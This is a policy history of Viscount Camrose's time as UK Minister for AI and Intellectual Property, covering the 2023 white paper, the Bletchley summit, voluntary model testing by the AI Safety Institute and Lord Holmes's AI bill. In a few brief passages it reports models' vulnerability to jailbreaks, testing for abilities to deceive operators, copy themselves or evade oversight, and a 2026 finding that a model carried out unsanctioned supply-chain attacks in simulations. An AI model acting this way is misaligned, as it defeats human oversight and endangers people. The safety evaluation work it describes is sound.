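# Viscount Camrose as UK Minister for AI and Intellectual Property, 2023 to 2024

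## The minister, his post and the policy he inherited

Jonathan Berry, 5th Viscount Camrose, is a Conservative member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. He was Minister for AI and Intellectual Property in Rishi Sunak's government from 7 March 2023 to 5 July 2024. His post was in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created a month before the appointment, and he spoke for the whole department in the Lords. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and governments in many countries were considering whether AI needed its own law. During Camrose's sixteen months in office, the British government did not yet want to legislate. It planned to collect evidence, leave AI to existing regulators, make voluntary agreements with AI companies, and legislate later if necessary. Camrose defended this policy on the testing of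 advanced AI, proposals for a general AI law, and the use of copyright works to train AI models.

### How he came to the job

Camrose worked for more than twenty years in organisational change and the adoption of new technology, with senior roles at Pfizer, BP and Shell, according to *Regulating AI in the UK*, Rembold's profile of him for Carnegie Mellon University. He took a master's degree there in 2000. He is neither a computer scientist nor a lawyer, and he told Rembold that he cares less about how a technology works than about what people can do with it. The policy he went on to defend similarly regulates the uses of AI and not the technology, but he did not design it.

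Camrose entered the House of Lords through a by-election procedure that no longer exists. He inherited the viscountcy in 2016, but a title alone gave no right to sit in the Lords. Ninety-two hereditary peers had kept seats there, and when a Conservative one died or retired, the party's remaining hereditary peers elected a successor from a list of people with titles. Camrose won one of these by-elections in March 2022, in the first round with 20 votes, according to the Chartered Institute of Trade Mark Attorneys' *Peer appointed as IP Minister* (2023). He had been in Parliament for eleven months when he became a minister. For the last five weeks before his appointment, he sat on the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, according to *Viscount Camrose*, a page on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records.

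### A junior minister in the Lords

Camrose was a parliamentary under-secretary of state throughout his time in the post, as the government's page, *Viscount Camrose*, and the notice with which the Intellectual Property Office (2023) welcomed him both confirm. This is the lowest of the three main ranks of minister in British departments. A secretary of state runs the department and sits in the cabinet, and ministers of state come next. An under-secretary looks after part of the department's work on the secretary of state's authority, and has to defend the agreed government line in public or resign. Rembold greatly overstates the job when he writes that the Prime Minister needed someone to "lead" the new department and that the chief whip rang Camrose to offer him that role.

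A minister in the Lords also represents the whole department there, because a secretary of state who sits in the Commons cannot speak in the Lords. This involves answering questions, replying to debates and taking the department's bills through the House. The government whips in the Lords list these ministers by department in *Ministers, Spokespersons and Whips in the House of Lords*. Camrose had this role for DSIT, so he spoke on many matters that other ministers ran. Parallel Parliament's *Medical Research Charities* (2023) records him answering for the talks on rejoining Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. In September 2023 he replied to a debate on a report about life online after the pandemic (Parallel Parliament, *Beyond Digital (COVID-19 Committee Report)*, 2023).

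When Camrose told peers that the government would not legislate yet, he was giving the government's position, as he was in almost everything he said in office. Hansard, the official record of debates, is good evidence of what that position was, but much weaker evidence that he chose it or even liked it.

Peers who disagreed with him could ask questions, move amendments to government bills, or introduce a bill of their own. A bill introduced by a member of either House who is not a minister is called a private member's bill. In the Lords it goes through the same stages as any other bill: a formal first reading, a second reading at which peers debate the principle and a minister gives the government's view, detailed scrutiny in committee and at report, and a third reading. It must then pass the Commons, where most such bills fail. The government controls nearly all the time in the Commons and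 leaves private members' bills only thirteen Fridays in a normal session, with MPs' own bills generally taken first. Any bill that has not passed by the end of the session fails. A minister in the Lords can therefore be courteous about a private member's bill, let it through every stage in that House without a vote against it, and still be confident that it will not become law. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbencher, used this route for his proposal to create an AI authority.

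### His brief, and the label "first AI minister"

His duties as a minister appear in IAPP's *The Viscount Camrose*, a speaker's biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which had him at a conference in 2024:

- "Supporting the delivery of HMG's AI programme in the Lords" (HMG is His Majesty's Government)
- cyber security
- intellectual property
- the Geospatial Commission, which dealt with location data, and Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency
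- all DSIT business in the Lords

Camrose was responsible for intellectual property, including the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the agency for copyright, patents, designs and trade marks. As worded, his AI role was limited to supporting a programme in the House of Lords.

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, was responsible for the programme, except for some weeks in the spring and summer of 2023 when Chloe Smith covered her maternity leave. Sunak, the Prime Minister, took a close personal interest in the risks of advanced AI and initiated the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. George Freeman, who had held the intellectual property brief before Camrose, became the department's science minister, responsible for research, innovation and space. In the Commons, MPs' questions about AI mostly went to the minister for technology and the digital economy, Paul Scully until November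 2023 and then Saqib Bhatti, both under-secretaries like Camrose.

Camrose can be called Britain's first AI minister on the basis of his title. CITMA described the post as newly created, and no earlier British minister seems to have had AI in the name of the job. In November 2023 he went before a Lords committee to answer for the government's policy on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. But he was only one of several ministers who decided AI policy, and among the more junior.

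Camrose's Labour successor, Feryal Clark, had a "substantially wider" role, according to CITMA's *Feryal Clark appointed Minister with responsibility for IP* (2024). Her official list of duties, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, explicitly includes AI regulation and the AI Security Institute (the later name of the AI Safety Institute). On 20 July 2026, Kanishka Narayan became the "first dedicated Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*. Narayan has a standing in government that Camrose never had. He attends cabinet, although he is not a full member of it, and in October 2026 he set out government policy on dangerous AI incidents in his own name, in a written statement to the Commons, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026).

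The intellectual property side of the job had suffered from high turnover. CITMA listed ten people who had held the brief between 2010 and 2023, three of them twice. It also noted that Camrose's portfolio was much narrower than his predecessors'. This should have left him more time for intellectual property, but the failed talks on AI and copyright took up much of that time.

### The March 2023 white paper

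*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, formally set out the government's plans for AI. The department published it on 29 March 2023, twenty-two days after Camrose took office. Donelan presented it to Parliament and signed the foreword. Much of its content was older than the department, because it developed a 2022 policy paper and drew on a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser.

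Camrose claimed no authorship of the White Paper when a committee of peers questioned him that November (Communications and Digital Select Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Baroness Stowell, the chair, had asked about the AI Council, a panel of outside experts that the government had recently disbanded. Camrose answered that the council had been instrumental in the main "deliverable before I took on the role, which was the AI White Paper". The paper was drafted before he became minister but published afterwards. Rembold's later profile credits him and his team with the framework, but his answer to the committee is the safer guide, since he had been minister for only three weeks when the paper appeared and had very little time to design anything.

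The department set out to fix the patchwork of existing laws that applied to many uses of AI. The Equality Act covered discriminatory algorithms, data protection law covered the handling of personal data, and product safety law covered some goods containing AI. But officials accepted that some risks fell into gaps between regulators' remits, and that companies could not always tell which rules applied. They gave the example of an imaginary insurer that wants to set prices by algorithm and has to work through data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law before it can be sure that its prices are fair.

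They did not propose a new law or a new regulator in response. They proposed five principles, for existing regulators to apply, each in its own field:

- *Safety, security and robustness.* An AI system should work reliably and resist attack, and the people responsible for it should keep assessing its risks.
- *Appropriate transparency and explainability.* People should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, to a degree that suits the risk, how the system reaches its results.
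- *Fairness.* AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair outcomes in markets.
- *Accountability and governance.* It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
- *Contestability and redress.* Someone whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

The case for using existing regulators was that the risks of an AI system depend on what people use it for. Donelan gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. The medicines regulator already knew about medical uses and was writing guidance on AI in medical devices. A single AI regulator would have had to learn about medicine, finance, transport and every other field where AI is used. The department also feared that rules set in statute would soon be out of date, and Donelan warned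 that "rushing to legislate too early" would burden businesses.

The principles had no legal force, and they gave regulators no new powers and companies no new duties. After a trial period, the department expected to legislate "when parliamentary time allows" to require regulators to have due regard to the principles. The government would drop this plan if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it. Because the duty would have applied only to regulators, a company training a very powerful general model, which no sector regulator supervised as such, would have faced no new obligation with or without the new law. This gap became more important as the debate moved to frontier AI, meaning models at or beyond the most advanced of their day.

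In *AI regulation* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned a central function to "coordinate, oversee, and evaluate" the framework. A team inside government would watch for risks across the economy, look for gaps between regulators, check whether the principles were having any effect, support trial schemes for new products and keep British practice compatible with rules abroad. The framework relied heavily on this team because the regulators had no shared law or boss, and someone had to notice what they all missed. The department had also conceded that some of them had little expertise in AI.

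Eight months later the team was only partly in place. Camrose told the committee that DSIT now had a central risk function to scan for emerging risks and advise regulators. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the department's deputy director for AI regulation, explained that officials had built the risk unit first and were still setting up the rest. When asked, she did not know the specific budget and offered to write to the committee with details. Officials often lack a figure to hand, so this does not prove neglect. But the case against a new law depended on this part of the plan more than any other, and it was still unfinished.

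Stowell also suggested to Camrose that the government had shifted its emphasis from opportunity to safety since March. He partly agreed, saying that the tone of the white paper, "if not the substance", had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, and that work on the summit and the AI Safety Institute had since moved the government's language towards safety. He thought the choice between the two was a false one, because people will not adopt AI that they have no reason to trust. This is a fair reply about the government's aims, but it does not settle whether voluntary measures can deliver safety, which his critics doubted.

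The department excluded copyright from the framework and left "the balancing of the rights of content producers and AI developers" to separate work on one of Vallance's recommendations. Camrose therefore inherited no settled policy where his two briefs, AI and intellectual property, overlapped.

### Tenure and later career

The dates of his posts come from UK Parliament's *Viscount Camrose*, except where another source is named.

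- **6 April 2022:** Camrose enters the Lords as an elected hereditary peer.
- **7 March 2023:** He becomes parliamentary under-secretary at DSIT.
- **5 July 2024:** He leaves office, the day after the Conservatives lose the general election.
- **1 September 2024:** He becomes a shadow minister for science, innovation and technology, questioning the Labour ministers who now do his old job.
- **29 April 2026:** He loses his seat, when an Act removing the hereditary peers takes effect.
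- **12 June 2026:** He becomes a life peer as Baron Berry, according to Civil Service World's *Latest civil service & public affairs moves*. The Conservative leader had nominated him, as the government announced in *Political Peerages May 2026* (2026).

The end of the shadow post is harder to date. Parliament's page gives 29 April 2026 as the end of both the post and his seat. Yet Hansard extracts in Westminster Brief's *Viscount Camrose* show him speaking for the Conservative benches again on 7 July, and asking on 21 July who would own AI policy now that the government was abolishing DSIT. He seems to have resumed the post on his return and held it until that month, when the *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026), published on 22 July, divided DSIT's work among other departments. He remains an active member of the Lords, and UK Parliament's voting record for *Viscount Camrose*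 shows him voting there in October 2026.

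## Testing advanced AI by voluntary agreement

The white paper did not assign a dedicated regulator to the most powerful general models. During 2023 the government decided instead that state experts would test these models with the consent of the companies that built them. Sunak and Donelan announced a taskforce for this in April. Sunak then asked the heads of leading AI companies for access to their newest models before release, and each agreed, according to Time. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June, DSIT had one AI researcher, as he recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

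### The Bletchley Park summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023, ministers, company heads and academics met at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The UK government (2023) announced on the first day that twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a shared account of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told MPs a week later that the declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

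The countries also backed a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Clifford compared it loosely to the work of the UN's climate panel. The report was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

Seven companies had published their safety policies before the summit, at Donelan's request: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Camrose told peers on 14 November that this would begin "a race to the top" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023)). The roundtable that Donelan chaired at Bletchley called for better policies within months and described them as a baseline that did not remove the need for governments to regulate, according to its summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

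Governments and companies reached the testing agreement on the second day, at a session that Sunak chaired for like-minded countries only. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and nine companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one. They recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The text did not specify what access a company had to give, or what would happen if it gave none.

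China was not part of this agreement. Clifford said the organisers had never intended to include it, because Chinese AI companies did not serve Western customers and Britain had no broad security co-operation with Beijing. Camrose had defended China's invitation to the summit that week, arguing that the world could not have one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for everyone else (City A.M.'s *UK minister*). The declaration brought China into the discussion of risks, but the division that worried him remained in testing.

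Ciaran Martin concluded in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety "for all the carping". This seems right as a judgement on the diplomacy. Clifford admitted that in the summer he would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

### Camrose's part in it

Sunak and Donelan chaired the summit, according to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Clifford and Jonathan Black, the Prime Minister's other representative, prepared it. Camrose chaired none of the roundtables on either day. The British chairs on the first day were Donelan and Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser. On the second day they were Donelan, the Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden and the Foreign Secretary James Cleverly, according to the 2 November summaries in the UK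 government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). These papers describe no role for Camrose in negotiating the declaration or the testing agreement.

His work was to explain the policy and meet people affected by it. He attended a roundtable with AI firms that Chloe Smith held while covering for Donelan, according to a UK government press release. International Business Times UK's *UK Government Announces Major Initiatives in Artificial Intelligence Policy* reported that he updated the Lords on AI policy on Donelan's behalf. In October he joined Donelan and Clifford at a two-hour meeting with more than 100 business leaders, which the trade association techUK organised (UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023)). At the summit he met Rajeev Chandrasekhar, an Indian technology minister, and they agreed to work together on the harm AI might do to users,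 according to OpenGov Asia.

On 27 November he launched guidelines for the secure development of AI. Britain had led the work on them, and 23 agencies in 18 countries had signed them. In December he went to New Delhi for a summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body. He told the news agency ANI that the partnership was important for making AI safe but that its machinery perhaps needed "a little bit of adjustment" (Lokmat Times, *AI has many use cases but safety is key*, 2023). At the summit, all 29 members, including Britain, agreed a declaration on collaboration, governance and inclusivity (Jain, *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence*, 2023).

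### The AI Safety Institute

Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, at the time of the Bletchley summit. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out three functions:

- It would test advanced AI systems. The tests would cover help for criminals and weapon-makers, harm to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that might let a model escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.
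- It would carry out and support basic research on AI safety, including research on how to test models better.
- It would pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public, on a voluntary basis.

The institute was not a regulator and would not decide whether a company could release a model. It also would not call any model safe because, according to its founding paper, tests may not reveal everything a model can do and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will hold. For example, if one tester fails to get instructions for a weapon out of a model, a more skilled tester may still succeed.

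Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, believed the institute had £100 million a year. Camrose put the figure at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, some £400 million in all, provided the institute continued to show its value. Emran Mian, the DSIT director general responsible for digital technologies, had already told MPs that the £100 million covered two financial years.

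### The government's case

Camrose gave his fullest defence of voluntary testing to the Communications and Digital Select Committee on 28 November 2023. He argued that safety was a precondition of adoption, but that AI was "fully understood by precisely nobody" and no country yet had the evidence needed for good legislation on frontier models. He said that by testing models and adjusting its approach as it learned, the government could design better interventions later and keep the industry's co-operation. Lizzie Greenhalgh, an official giving evidence with him, added that the institute could start work at once, whereas legislation would take time.

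Clifford gave MPs a stronger argument for involving the state. Companies lack the secret knowledge of weapons and cyber threats that some tests require. He also expected OpenAI to face much more pressure to release the next version of GPT early. It had tested GPT-4 for six months before release, but it had no serious rival then. Such pressure is a good reason for government testing, though it also gives companies a motive to keep the government's tests short.

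The weak point in Camrose's case is his argument that because AI is poorly understood, government testers' access to it should be voluntary. If nobody understands a technology, it makes sense not to write detailed rules about how to build it. But a law that only required companies to admit government testers would need much less knowledge, because the testing would be a way to gain it. Greenhalgh's point about speed is a better defence of what the government did in 2023, but it gets weaker each year the arrangement lasts.

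In its report of February 2024, the committee also criticised ministers for shifting their focus from opportunity to safety. Stowell had suggested this earlier, and Camrose had partly accepted it. The committee said the government had come to take too narrow a view of AI safety and urged it to rebalance its strategy.

Stowell linked the change to the end of the AI Council. Some had suggested that the council failed to alert ministers to the rise of large language models, and Dame Wendy Hall had told the committee that it wrote to a minister in 2022. Camrose said it would be unfair to claim that the council had failed, and regretted that anyone had that impression. Its members' terms had ended, and its quarterly meetings had left officials always preparing for one meeting or responding to the last. He preferred a pool of experts, including former council members, whom the department could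 consult as needed. This was faster, but a standing council can raise subjects that ministers would rather avoid, and experts who wait to be consulted have less chance to do so.

### What the companies had agreed to hand over

Camrose told the committee that the largest AI labs had promised to "hand over their safety plans and models" so that the government could evaluate them. A little later he said they had done so "uniquely to us".

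Clifford had described the agreement to MPs in more modest terms twenty days earlier. The government wanted access to models in the form that the public would have. It was not asking for full access to the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that allow anyone with a copy to run it. Testers would use a chatbot if that was the only way customers could use the model, but they needed to be able to retrain the model if customers could retrain it on their own data. Only a model that its maker planned to publish in full had to be tested in full. Lawyers and officials were still negotiating detailed access agreements with three labs. Clifford also said that the companies' agreement was non-binding and that they could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow".

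His rule about access is sensible for a model that behaves as its maker intends and stays on the systems where its maker put it, but it does not cover theft. The institute's own founding paper listed poorly secured weights among the things that could let attackers misuse a model, and someone who steals the weights can remove safeguards that a chatbot user cannot.

"Hand over" was therefore misleading if peers took it to mean the government would receive copies of the models. "Uniquely to us" was also hard to reconcile with an agreement that included ten other governments and institutions, although Britain had secured its own earlier promises of access and was the first to build an institute to use them. The government's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023) names only seven companies that had published safety plans, and Mistral and xAI, the other two companies in the testing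 agreement, are not among them.

Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that the institute had begun to test models from leading companies before release. In May he gave one example, a frontier model that he did not name, and said he would share more in due course. Six months after Bletchley, the access that companies had promised had led to some testing, but the public could not tell which companies had kept their promise.

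### The first year

The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by May. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, who became the institute's chief technology officer. In April Donelan signed an agreement with Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, for the British and American institutes to work together on tests and standards.

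The institute published its first results in May. It had tested five publicly available language models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) summarised the findings. Several models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates. Several could solve simple hacking challenges meant for school pupils but struggled with those meant for university students. Two could finish short software tasks but could not plan longer ones. All five remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and some gave harmful answers even without them.

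These results were the kind of useful evidence that Camrose had promised, but they soon went out of date as models improved. Inspect, the institute's testing software, may have mattered more. The institute released it for free that month, and other governments and some leading developers now use it.

That same month, Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second AI summit, in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Governments agreed that frontier models should not have certain abilities, such as helping with chemical and biological weapons or evading human oversight, unless their developers took suitable precautions. These commitments were again voluntary. Bengio's group had published its interim scientific report a few days before the summit.

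Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that by November 2024 the institute had evaluated 16 models and run several joint tests with the American government. It had worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The total includes work done after Camrose left office in July 2024, and Ilott and Leung do not say how many of the 16 models the institute saw before release. They repeated that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it could not publish all the results, because many contained sensitive material.

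### Sanctions, company influence and present harms

The Bishop of Leeds asked Camrose what sanction a company would face if it refused to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose answered that the company might be breaking an existing rule, in which case existing penalties would apply. If not, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed to regulate quickly. The threat of a law can make companies co-operate, but Parliament would still have to pass the law after a company refused, and by then the model might already be on sale.

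A month before, Camrose had seemed to want more than a voluntary agreement. On 24 October, when Baroness Jones of Whitchurch asked why the government was seeking voluntary guidelines, he replied that the White House had secured the existing voluntary agreement and that "it needs to be codified to make it non-voluntary". He said the summit would discuss this, but it ended with another voluntary agreement.

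Critics also feared that the large AI companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported that participants in meetings before the summit had warned that complicated rules could favour technology giants over small firms. Camrose told City A.M. that he "would absolutely hate" to see the big labs capture regulation. He told the committee that the big labs had dominated the company places at Bletchley because they were closest to building frontier models, and that the government would help smaller firms with skills and computing power. These replies address the worry about competition but not the institute's dependence on the companies it tests. Those companies can withdraw its access, and the institute planned to take staff from them on secondment.

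The third complaint, from Labour's technology spokespeople among others, was that ministers talked about future catastrophes and neglected disinformation, bias and lost jobs. Camrose told UKTN that frontier risks were "just one piece" of the puzzle and that other international bodies were already working on the rest. He seems to have been concerned about present harms too, since he told City A.M. that his biggest immediate worry was deepfakes and their effect on democracy. Delegates at the summit also discussed these subjects, and officials showed them a model that gave less ambitious advice when the person asking appeared to be working class.

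The institute's early record partly supports the critics, however. When the Bishop asked whether it employed ethicists, Camrose did not know. An official, Sam Cannicott, cited its planned work on social harms and the involvement of Rumman Chowdhury, a researcher in that field. By February Chowdhury had stepped back from her role there to concentrate on other projects. The results published in May covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous agents, but had no section on harm to society.

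### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said its expertise would help protect Britain from people who wanted to use AI to attack the country. Fortune (2025) wrote that his announcement echoed the US Vice President, JD Vance, who had told a summit in Paris that week that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which narrowed the wide remit Camrose's department had given it.

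The AI Security Institute has continued its main work, testing leading models before and after release. It now has £66 million a year, almost exactly the sum that Camrose gave. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) called it the only well-resourced institute of its kind. In September 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models (AI Security Institute).

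The institute's legal position has changed much less than Labour planned. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung expected the government to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called "a critical step" towards the power and independence it needed. Parliament does not appear to have passed an Act to do this. The institute is still part of government, without a regulator's powers, and relies on companies to let it test their models before release.

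## Whether to pass an AI law: the government and Lord Holmes

Ministers defended voluntary testing partly by promising to legislate if it failed. On 6 February 2024 Donelan presented the white paper response to Parliament, in which the government explained for the first time what would make it impose duties on AI developers. Camrose then had to defend this position in the Lords against Lord Holmes of Richmond, a member of his own party. Holmes had introduced a bill to regulate AI the previous November and thought it was already time to legislate.

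### The white paper response

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had received 409 written replies to its consultation and met 364 people. Over half of those who replied agreed that the five principles would cover the main risks if regulators applied them well. Some worried that nobody could enforce the principles without a statute. The department kept them non-statutory for the time being.

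The government announced more than £100 million, of which £10 million was for regulators' skills and tools. Nearly £90 million was for nine research hubs and a research partnership with the United States, according to the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. Camrose later told peers that the whole package would train regulators and support AI research, which was accurate but hid how small the regulators' share was. The department asked fourteen regulators, from Ofcom to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, to publish plans by 30 April. Each plan was to describe the AI risks in the regulator's field, what it was doing about them, whether it had the right skills, and what it would do over the next year. If the £10 million had been divided equally, each of the fourteen would have received about £700,000.

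The department also accepted that general-purpose models did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train them. A flaw in one such model could cause harm in both hospitals and recruitment, and the regulators in those fields might have no power over the company that made it.

In an imaginary case illustrating the problem, an accountancy firm called Count Your Pennies Ltd buys a tool that shortlists job applicants from a British company, Quantum Talent Technologies. A well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, is rejected and brings a discrimination claim. The tool discriminates because its maker built it on a general model that a foreign company had trained on biased employment records. Under equality law, the accountancy firm would usually be liable, and in limited circumstances the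 toolmaker would be too. It would be difficult to hold the foreign developer liable, although it was in the best position to prevent the harm. The department feared that developers would have too little reason to fix such faults and that other firms would be afraid to buy AI tools.

### When the government would legislate

Any binding requirements would apply only to the few companies building the most powerful general-purpose models. The department proposed to identify these models by the computing power used to train them and their results in tests of risky abilities.

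Computing power and ability tests each make up for a weakness in the other. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, so a regulator could be warned early. But better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computing power, so a fixed limit would soon catch the wrong models. Tests measure ability more directly, but only once there is a model to test. The department thought the combination predicted abilities reasonably well for the moment. It wanted thresholds that it could change quickly, but gave no figures. The duties might cover openness about training data, risk management, company governance, and action against misuse or unfair bias.

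The government set five conditions for legislating:

1. Existing safeguards were no longer adequate.
2. It had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
3. It was not sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
4. Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.
5. It was confident that a law would significantly reduce the risks without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

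These are sensible questions to ask before passing any law, but together they are very demanding conditions. The department had nearly conceded that existing powers were inadequate when it described the gap between regulators. It had also warned that competition might push companies to act against the public good, which is a reason to doubt voluntary measures. Ministers could still decline to act because they had not found the right remedy or were not confident enough in it. None of the conditions had a deadline or a test that an outsider could apply, and none took account of the harm that might occur in the meantime.

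### Lord Holmes's case and his bill

Holmes gave three reasons for a law at second reading on 22 March 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024). He thought Britain needed a law to secure the benefits of AI, some of the greatest of which could come in education and healthcare. He also argued that deepfakes threatened democracy in a year of many elections, and that good regulation attracts investment. He asked for "right-sized regulation", rejecting the choice between heavy rules and none. He gave examples of ordinary people who might be turned down by an AI system for a job interview, a loan or a liver transplant, often without knowing that AI was involved.

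His bill, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, had nine clauses. The main proposals and Camrose's answers at second reading were as follows.

| Lord Holmes's proposal | Camrose's answer |
|---|---|
| An AI Authority to make regulators take account of AI, find gaps between them, review existing law and monitor risks (clause 1) | A central function inside DSIT was the right mechanism "at present". The government might later reconsider where to put it. |
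| The white paper's five principles in statute, with others on testing, equality and proportionate burdens (clause 2) | The government expected to give regulators a duty to have regard to its principles, but only after a trial period. |
| Sandboxes, in which firms try out new products on real customers with a regulator's help (clause 3) | He agreed that they were useful, and pointed to a new advisory service run by four regulators. |
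| An AI officer in every business that develops, deploys or uses AI, responsible for its safe and unbiased use (clause 4) | It was too soon for this even at the developers of the most capable systems, and the burden would be out of proportion for most uses. |
| A record, for the authority, of all third-party data and intellectual property used in training, with an assurance of informed consent (clause 5) | The government would soon give an update on AI and copyright. |
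| Labels and health warnings on products and services involving AI, and a chance to refuse consent (clause 5) | No labelling technology had yet proved workable at scale. |
| Audits of businesses' AI by accredited outsiders (clause 5) | He did not address this. |
| A long-term programme of public engagement (clause 6) | He did not address this. |

The remaining clauses defined AI broadly, let ministers create offences and fines, and applied the law to the whole United Kingdom.

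The two sides were close on the AI Authority. Most of its functions came from the white paper's plan for a central function, and Holmes said it would not be much bigger in scope than the unit in DSIT. Unlike that unit, the authority would have been required by law. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, thought a small body within a ministry could not provide enough openness or independence. But the bill would have let ministers change the authority's functions or dissolve it after consultation, so it would have been less permanent than its supporters might have wanted. Ministers could also have amended much of the law by regulation, which weakened Camrose's objection that it would go out of date.

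Camrose's objection to AI officers was stronger. As drafted, the clause covered a corner shop that used a chatbot to answer emails. Opening the debate, Holmes had said that the officer was a role, not an extra employee, and that burdens had to be proportionate. But a small business would still have had to name someone and understand the duty. Camrose's answer on sandboxes did not match the proposal, because a service that advises firms about rules does not let them test a product on customers.

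Most speakers welcomed the bill. Lord Young of Cookham said he had looked in the government's papers for a list of all the regulators and what they regulated, and had not found one. Baroness Kidron quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which had called the government's approach "all eyes, no hands". Opposition came mainly from Conservatives. Baroness Stowell disagreed with the idea of an AI authority and feared that extensive rules would entrench the big technology companies. Lord Ranger doubted that any single authority could manage the technology and thought health warnings would damage trust.

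The bill also did little to address the gap that the government itself had admitted. It set no threshold for powerful models and no special rules for their developers. A company training a frontier model would have had to keep records, appoint an officer and accept audits, but most of these duties would have applied to any business using AI. Holmes was mainly concerned with harm that AI was already doing, while the government, when it considered binding requirements, focused on a few developers and what they might build next.

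### Whether enough was known

Camrose had been moving towards a law for some time. On 24 July 2023 he told peers that the white paper was a first step and that the government was "unafraid to take further steps if needed" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). On 14 November he said ministers were "by no means anti legislation" but opposed legislating before fully understanding the technology. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether he was embarrassed that the government seemed to put regulating London's pedicabs ahead of regulating AI. Camrose said he was not, and quoted the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who had compared regulating AI now to regulating commercial air travel in 1925 (Parallel Parliament).

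Two weeks later he went further. When asked about mandatory safety tests, he told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that "there will inevitably come a point when binding requirements will be placed" on both regulators and the companies they regulate, but he had no timetable. The white paper had proposed a duty only for regulators. Officials were already working on the white paper response, so he was probably describing agreed policy before it was published.

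By March 2024, Camrose and Holmes both expected a law, but they disagreed about whether anyone yet knew enough to write it and about the consequences of waiting. Holmes asked what the government would learn in the next twelve months. Camrose said that the government was consulting experts and would publish an update later in the year, but he did not say what it would need to learn before writing a law.

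The strength of Camrose's argument depends on the risk. In early 2024, little was known about whether frontier models could help someone make a weapon, or how to test for this reliably, so a law that specified the tests in detail might well have specified the wrong ones. Much more was known about unfair recruitment tools. The department had already described who would suffer, who could prevent the harm and why equality law might not cover them, and another year of testing frontier models would have added little to that. Camrose's better reply on everyday harm was that AI was already subject to data protection, equality, competition and human rights law. This is true, but Ms Smith's case started from existing law and identified gaps in it.

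The comparison with air travel does not help his case much either. Britain began regulating civil flying in 1919, with licences for pilots and certificates of airworthiness, and the United States followed in 1926. Governments required these basic checks before jet airliners existed, even though nobody in 1925 could have written good rules for jets. This history supports a short law that Parliament can build on at least as well as it supports having no law.

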